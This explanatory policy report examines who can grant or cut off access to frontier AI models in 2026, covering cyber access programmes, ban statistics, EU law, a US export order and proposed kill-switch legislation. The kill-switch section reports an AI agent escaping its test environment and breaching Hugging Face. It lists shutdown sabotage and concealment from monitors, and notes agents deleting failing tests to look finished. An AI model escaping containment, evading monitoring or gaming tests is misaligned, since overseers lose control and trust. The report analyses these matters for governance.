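OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates to 10 August. With Blue, some models refuse fewer requests for defensive work. Red gives approved organisations access to specialised cyber models as well, though the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval.

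OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It does not publish how much each factor counts. A small firm that protects only a few clients could find the last factor hard to meet. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, and they must pass an identity check. If they fail the check, they can retry only when the system offers another attempt. OpenAI warns that its support staff cannot overturn the result or give details of the checks behind it.

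In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher described passing the identity check but still being rejected by OpenAI's system. This happened four or five times, and each time the system invited another try. OpenAI's representative replied that the programme did not support retries or appeals. A colleague on the same team got in after trying different devices, and Anthropic had approved the researcher for its own programme at once. The researcher suspected a software fault, but nobody who could check would confirm or rule it out. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason that it did not share.

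OpenAI has since admitted to a fault in its verification process and apologised. It removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts and asked those users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of getting access back. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract for organisations in the programme, also allows the company to suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund.

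### Suspensions, bans and reversals

Business customers get some protection from their contracts. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company must give 30 days' notice to end an agreement for its own convenience. It can suspend service much faster if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken its policies, that the law forbids the service, or that supplying it has become materially more expensive. Anthropic then promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Disputes go to informal talks for 45 days and then to private arbitration, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for nearly everyone else. A company whose product runs on Claude could lose its own customers before an arbitrator heard the case.

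Anthropic users whose personal accounts are banned can fill in an appeal form, which the company's Safeguards team reviews. That team also designs the systems that detect violations, so the review is not independent. OpenAI links to its own appeal form in its deactivation emails. A recruiter of security staff wrote on OpenAI's forum that pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT had led to a ban for "cyber abuse". The recruiter's post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, describes a standard reply that upheld the ban and ruled out further appeals. The recruiter concluded that no human had read the appeal, although a standard reply does not prove that.

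Anthropic publishes totals every six months, and the latest are in *System Trust and Reporting*. The 2024 figures come from an earlier edition, Anthropic (2025). For late 2025, the January 2026 edition gives the number of bans, and the campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces the company's appeal figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 10,000 bans |
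|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 37 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the reversal rate tripled. Anthropic restored tens of thousands of accounts on appeal in half a year. The figures don't show why the reversal rate rose. Anthropic's detection systems may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or people with better cases may have appealed.

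They also give little indication of how many bans were wrong. Users appealed only about 3.5 percent of the bans in early 2026. If all the unappealed bans were right, the only mistakes were the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million mistakes in total. The lower figure is probably closer, because people who create accounts in bulk for spam or fraud have little reason to appeal. But some innocent users don't appeal either, and both estimates assume that Anthropic judged the appeals correctly. Finding the real error rate would require an outside check on a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

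Anthropic does not break these totals down by reason or country, so a traveller who signed up in the wrong place counts the same as a suspected hacker. The totals also leave out people who never got an account and people the Cyber Verification Program turned down.

### How far EU platform law reaches

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online services some of the protections that these company procedures lack. Under Article 17, a company that stores users' content must give reasons when it suspends an account because that content is illegal or breaks its terms. It must state the facts, the rule it applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small firms, to let users complain for free for at least six months after the decision, and bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. Under Article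 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the user pays little or nothing.

The EU Digital Services Act was not written with chatbots in mind, and the companies apply it to only part of what they sell. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the law. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI lists ChatGPT, its search function, its catalogue of custom chatbots, its developer forum and its Sora video service, but not the interface that businesses use to connect their software to its models. OpenAI accepts that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not specify in the letter which ones.

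On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service in the strictest category of the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6 percent of global revenue. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say the new duties include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers. They consider it unsettled how far these duties extend beyond search to ordinary chat.

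The designation expands auditing more than it expands users' ability to contest decisions. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store users' information and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that definition well, even if ChatGPT is designated a search engine. A banned user in Lyon may therefore benefit from an audit of OpenAI's systems but still have no legal right to an outside review of the ban.

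The DSA gives refused applicants even less protection. Article 17 covers penalties for content that a user has provided, so it does not require OpenAI to explain why it turned down a French security firm for Daybreak Red, or Anthropic to justify a decision about who owns a company. The DSA also protects only users in the EU, so it does not cover the university in Malaysia.

### How much discretion should a company have?

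A private company can normally choose its customers, and AI developers also have safety reasons to be selective. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because an attacker can try to steer the model towards harm. It therefore lets business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest repairs, but not give the model other instructions. This gives many defenders part of the benefit without anyone having to judge whether each one is trustworthy. Anthropic also bans far too many accounts to hold a hearing before each ban, with about 63,000 banned a day in early 2026.

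But a company's safety reasons can be hard to separate from its commercial ones. Axios notes that selective access also lets developers make money from models they consider too dangerous for general sale. The security researcher Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programmes to the checks that banks run on customers, and finds it unclear whether Anthropic is protecting the public or protecting itself from lawsuits. In a Microsoft case, the stated reason appears to have been purely commercial. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems*, reports applying for looser content filters on Microsoft-hosted OpenAI models. Microsoft refused, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", which meant that Bell's organisation was not a "managed customer". Microsoft was not accepting applications for that status.

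A refused customer can try another developer, as the researcher whom OpenAI rejected had already done. That does not help if the main suppliers all exclude the customer's country, or if only one has a model good enough for the work. In June, about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so most of those it was keeping out were not suspected of misuse.

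The best argument for withholding reasons is that a criminal could use them to get past the next check. This is convincing for the signals that expose a forged passport or a network of fake accounts, but much weaker for criteria that a company has already published. If a company told a testing firm that its certificate was in the wrong name, or that the firm had been registered for only ten months, an attacker would learn nothing new and an honest applicant could fix the problem. Both companies could also let a second employee review a refusal without revealing how their fraud checks work.

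Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. For now, Anthropic decides most applications alone and reviews those for its highest tier with the US government.

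## How did the US government come to decide who may use particular models?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Over the following months, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models and then restored their access, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit a new model to customers that officials approved. By October Anthropic was reviewing every applicant for its highest cybersecurity tier together with the US government. Congress passed no law giving the government this role.

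### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) three days later. The order gave several departments 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary review for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

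Under the order, a developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not limit how long the partners can then have the model before the public does, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, instead describes the 30 days as a period before public release.

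Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). That draft gave the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the departments must consult.

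The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But the order leaves the departments' existing legal powers intact, so it did not stop Commerce from using export law against two models ten days later. The order also creates no right that a private party can enforce against the government, so a company that officials reject as a trusted partner has no claim under it.

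### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version. At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

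The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a German engineer in Chicago would still have had access. Even the photo ID checks that Anthropic now uses might not solve the problem, since most US driving licences do not show citizenship.

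Reporters who saw the letter described its reasons differently. Bloomberg found that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts could be right if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it. That would also fit Anthropic's complaint, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

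### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that someone found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that officials described the method only verbally, and that it mostly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

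The fullest version of the government's account comes from David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside Anthropic's. Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the administration and Anthropic demonstrated it, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), an anonymous senior official similarly complained of Anthropic's "recklessness".

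The claim that Anthropic refused to act comes from Sacks and unnamed officials, and Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention a request to act. The dispute over how serious the jailbreak was would be easier to settle, because an independent tester could try the same task on GPT-5.5. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former Facebook security chief, told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the industry thought the action had a factual basis. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, which gives his statement some weight, but it is one expert's opinion and not a published test.

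Some observers suspected that the export order was motivated by a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. These points make the suspicion reasonable, but they are not direct evidence of why Lutnick signed the letter.

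### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, "Annex A", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered major US companies and government agencies, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). One anonymous source, cited in *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), put the number of organisations at more than 100.

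Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. That makes more sense if officials were mainly concerned with who was using the models rather than what the models could do, because they could check a list of organisations but not Fable's users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions by Anthropic's count.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 20 customers had approval, and OpenAI did not name them. The company said that the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold, and that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". It expected to make the model more broadly available within weeks.

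OpenAI restricted the model at the administration's request, but the decision was formally its own, so a customer left off the list would struggle to identify any government act to challenge. Anthropic, by contrast, had a signed letter citing legal provisions, which lawyers and courts could examine. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, objected that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

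Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after taking them down. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests something had changed. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

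Two changes are public. The 26 June letter recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without explaining what that meant. According to RANE (2026), Anthropic also announced that Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users regained access to a somewhat less useful product. It is unclear whether the government required this change or Anthropic offered it. Anthropic made its commitment on future releases while one of its main products was still under an export order, so it is hard to call that commitment voluntary.

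### Who was choosing the recipients in July?

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, which developers had previously decided. The report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) added that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval, through a programme called Gold Eagle. It draws on CNBC's reporting, so it does not independently confirm it.

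A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases, and the White House called participation voluntary. This doesn't quite contradict the report, because a government can leave a company free to release a model and still decide who receives it first. The June order provides for officials to help choose the trusted partners.

The on-the-record evidence is enough to show that the government had some say over who received access. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had a list of approved organisations attached, and OpenAI said publicly that its customers needed approval. The joint review for Anthropic's top tier also supports this conclusion. Only the broader claim, that the government rather than the developer makes the final decision on every recipient, depends on the anonymous sources.

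### The unpublished framework

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether developers could really decline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

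More than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed the framework at a closed White House meeting the next day. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that officials disclosed the details only to those attending. Some attendees were still discussing another meeting to settle details, so calling the framework "final" may have been premature. The White House had split the lead among the national cyber director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary.

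Two people at the meeting said the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. The government would therefore review only models that their developers can still withdraw. One practical reason is that the best open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to join a voluntary American scheme, but that does not explain why American open-weight models are left out too.

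Secrecy also affects competition, because a large developer that has read the framework can plan a release around it, whereas a start-up cannot. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to hide what it can do. That reason does not apply to how long a review takes, who conducts it, or how an organisation can become a trusted partner.

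Members of Congress had been asking for the rules since June. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked Commerce to identify its legal authorities and explain how it had evaluated the models. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its evaluation standards and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. Members of both parties have backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the scheme was voluntary in name but that companies could not refuse once the White House saw a security risk.

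The developers want different things from a law. Anthropic favours mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", in the month that Commerce sent its letter. OpenAI wants a single federal standard in place of state laws. Google proposes an industry-backed body under federal supervision to check voluntary safety audits.

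The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it again. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America.

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate voluntary accord. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. No one announced any means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The auditors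 would examine each company's controls on its models, but their role in the published commitments does not include checking whether officials chose trusted partners fairly.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The June letter was lawful only if the cited provisions covered the danger, the models fell under the export regulations, and giving someone access to a model counted as exporting it.

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this an odd choice for an order that covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce could reply that a user in Canada might pass access on to a Chinese intelligence unit, but an American could do the same. Lutnick also did not explain which military intelligence uses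 the models made possible.

The letter also relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Act sets out an interagency process for identifying such technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. That may be right for a letter under section 744.22, but it is harder to defend under section 4817 unless the government had already identified models like these through the interagency process.

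Anthropic could argue that the models fall outside the regulations, which exempt widely disseminated software. This argument is plausible, according to the Harvard essay, but it conflicts with Anthropic's better one. If customers never receive the model, it is difficult to claim that Anthropic has disseminated it widely.

The better argument concerns the meaning of "export". Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American chip firm may therefore need a licence to show an Iranian engineer a restricted design in its California office. The rule can apply to a foreign user of Fable in Chicago only if Anthropic "releases" technology by answering a prompt.

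BIS's past guidance suggests that it does not. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The service resembles cloud computing, which BIS has long treated as outside its regulations. Rozenshtein reads the House's January vote for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers saw the same gap.

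Commerce's most promising reply is that users could "distill" a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison helps foreign users in the United States more than those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. The risk of distillation is also a better argument for limiting how many questions a user may ask than for banning even one, because distillation requires so many.

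Commerce could have tried to control something other than access. The weights are the easiest fit, because they are the technology itself and an employee who handles them probably receives a release. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would miss ordinary users and mainly affect foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. BIS also had no working licensing category for weights, since it had never enforced the one in the Diffusion Rule.

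The model's answers could also count as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Answers plainly reach the user, which avoids the argument about release. However, most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. To block all access on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, so the legal question again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

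Sanctions law is broader in one respect, since US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of sanctions against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Sanctions law also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The later Harvard essay is more persuasive because it tests the provisions that Lutnick actually cited, and it concludes that the legal backing is "novel and uncertain". A software company called Legion Legaltech raised similar objections in a lawsuit on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later. BIS attached its November control on remote computing to the chip, so it did not have to argue that using a service over a network is an export.

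### Measured against an accountable decision

The letter to Anthropic supplied more of the seven parts of an accountable decision than the quieter selection of customers did.

| Part | The 12 June letter | The selection of early customers |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A rule on military intelligence, with no test for AI models | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
| Identified decision-maker | Lutnick signed it | Several offices share the lead |
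| Record | Letters that reporters obtained, but no published technical evaluation | No public record of who applied or why officials approved them |
| Notice | Anthropic learned of the order as it took effect | A rejected organisation may never know that officials considered it |
| Statement of reasons | A general danger, without specific facts | None published |
| Appeal to someone else | Apparently to the head of BIS, who works under Lutnick | No known route |
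| Outside audit | None announced | None announced |

To appeal, Anthropic would have had to ask Kessler to overrule a superior's letter. There was no fixed deadline for a decision, and the order would normally have stayed in force in the meantime. Negotiating was the sensible choice, and it worked within three weeks. But a negotiation does not produce a ruling, so the next developer to receive such a letter will not know which of Anthropic's arguments succeeded.

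The letter was also harder for outsiders to check because it was confidential. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared before the text was public and discussed Commerce's power to send such letters over weapons of mass destruction, but Lutnick had relied on the provision about military intelligence. Once the text was out, Congress could question the decision and Kessler had to defend it at a hearing, but nobody outside Commerce had the authority to reverse it quickly.

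Anthropic could send engineers to Washington, but a hospital in Lyon that had built a tool on Fable 5 received no letter, had no part in the talks and had no way to show that it posed no risk. Annex A did not help the hospital, because the list covered only Mythos 5 and only organisations that officials already trusted.

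## Who else can cut off access, and could the power be shared?

The hospital in Lyon lost Fable 5 because of a letter from Washington, but Anthropic could have cut off the hospital's access without one. So could the cloud company whose servers run the model, or a French regulator with the power to block the service. The times in this table are the fastest each party can act. Contracts and local law often require them to act more slowly.

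| Who | What they can withdraw | How fast | Notice | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Undelivered chips, repairs and software updates, but not the use of ordinary chips already installed | Days | Depends on the sales contract, which is usually confidential | The chip maker, unless a government rule caused the stop |
| Cloud providers | Rented computing power, stored data, email | Minutes to hours | Depends on the contract, and can be none | The provider, sometimes under pressure from a court |
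| Model companies | Access to models on their own servers, but not weights they have published | Minutes for one account, hours for a whole model | Anthropic gives business customers 30 days when it ends a contract for convenience, but can suspend them at once | The company, or the government if it ordered the stop |
| Supplier governments | Export licences and standing authorisations | The same day, by letter | From none to several months | Usually the agency that acted |
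| Host governments | Permits, electricity, local access to a service, the machines themselves | Hours if they use force, months if they follow ordinary procedure | Depends on local law | The ministry or regulator that acted, or a local court |

Host governments have much more power to cut off access than to restore it. Malaysia could close a data centre within its borders, but it could not make Nvidia ship replacement chips or make Anthropic accept a customer. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing how it handled privacy.

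### A refinery, a prosecutor and an army unit

In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams messaging. Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had lost access to its own data and to software it had paid for. It argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services after about a week, when the case was about to be heard, so the court never decided whether the suspension was lawful.

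No government is known to have ordered that suspension. Microsoft acted on its own interpretation of what the EU sanctions required of an American company with an Indian customer. It quickly reversed the suspension once the customer had gone to court, which suggests that the legal duty was less clear than the suspension implied, though Microsoft did not publish its reasoning.

It is harder to establish who decided to cut off the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025, and American companies that serve a person under such sanctions risk penalties. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It also said it had been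 in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if only one account was disconnected, but they don't establish whether Microsoft or the court's staff disconnected it. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product.

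Microsoft has also cut off a customer when no sanctions required it to. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. In May, Microsoft had said that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

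The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted. Seven weeks' warning would have let the hospital in Lyon find another model, but it also lets a customer accused of mass surveillance keep everything it collected.

### The chip plants in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC make chips at plants in China using American equipment. For years they held "validated end-user" status, which let the plants receive many controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. At the end of August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from the two South Korean companies' plants in 120 days. A few days later TSMC disclosed that its Nanjing plant would lose the status on the same date, 31 December.

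BIS said it intended to license the goods needed to keep existing plants running, but not goods for expanding them or upgrading their technology. Around the turn of the year it gave the companies annual licences for 2026. The plants kept operating, but their permission, which previously had no end date, now lapses unless BIS renews it.

The companies had four months to negotiate and two friendly governments to help them. They were treated far better than Nayara, even though the goods were arguably more sensitive than a refinery's email. The amount of notice seems to have depended less on the danger than on who a sudden stop would hurt, since a halt at these plants would have disrupted the world's supply of memory chips.

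### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next day Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in response, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend an account, stop a model from answering, end all access or shut the model down. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

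The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. That means one of these, outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

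The last item is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and agents do such things regularly. But an official can use the emergency power only after something on the list has happened. Good evidence that a model was about to attack a power grid would not be enough on its own, although the last item is so broad that some earlier incident would usually qualify.

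The bill covers models whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue threshold could exempt a new model during its first year on sale, because it earned nothing the year before. CISA would update both definitions every year and could close this gap. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill as written would not cover open-weight models.

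A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The petition would not pause the order. The bill does not specify how closely the judges should examine the Secretary's finding or when an order would expire. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, $20 million is about fifteen times its average daily revenue from the model.

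Anthropic would have been better off under this procedure than under the June export order, because it would have had access to a court and a deadline. CISA would also have to check that the company had complied, and the Secretary would have to report the incident and the order to Congress. But the hospital in Lyon could not petition anyone and would gain only a notification, which the company must send "to the extent practicable".

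The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that attackers would exploit a mandatory shutdown system. Its example is an encryption chip that the National Security Agency designed in 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. The comparison is weaker for models that run on their developer's own servers, because the developer can already turn them off. Anthropic took two models offline in June, though no law required it to have a switch. The bill has the Secretary order the company to act, rather than connecting the government directly to the switch, which would create a new weakness.

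CyberScoop makes a better point about testing. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agent when the agent broke into Hugging Face. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.) A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent reached another company's servers. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

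A company can probably stop its own AI faster than any outside order could. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI now has an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent behaves dangerously. Staff must pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

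### Location checks and expiring licences

A chip maker has little control over an ordinary chip after delivering it. Two technical proposals would change that, and one would create much more power than the other.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply together travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Guangzhou, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. Smugglers cannot speed up the reply, so they would have to extract the key from the chip to fake a nearby location. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a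 congested network in Malaysia could also cause one.

The check gives BIS or Nvidia a reason to ask questions, and they could then refuse the owner more chips, but the check itself does not turn anything off.

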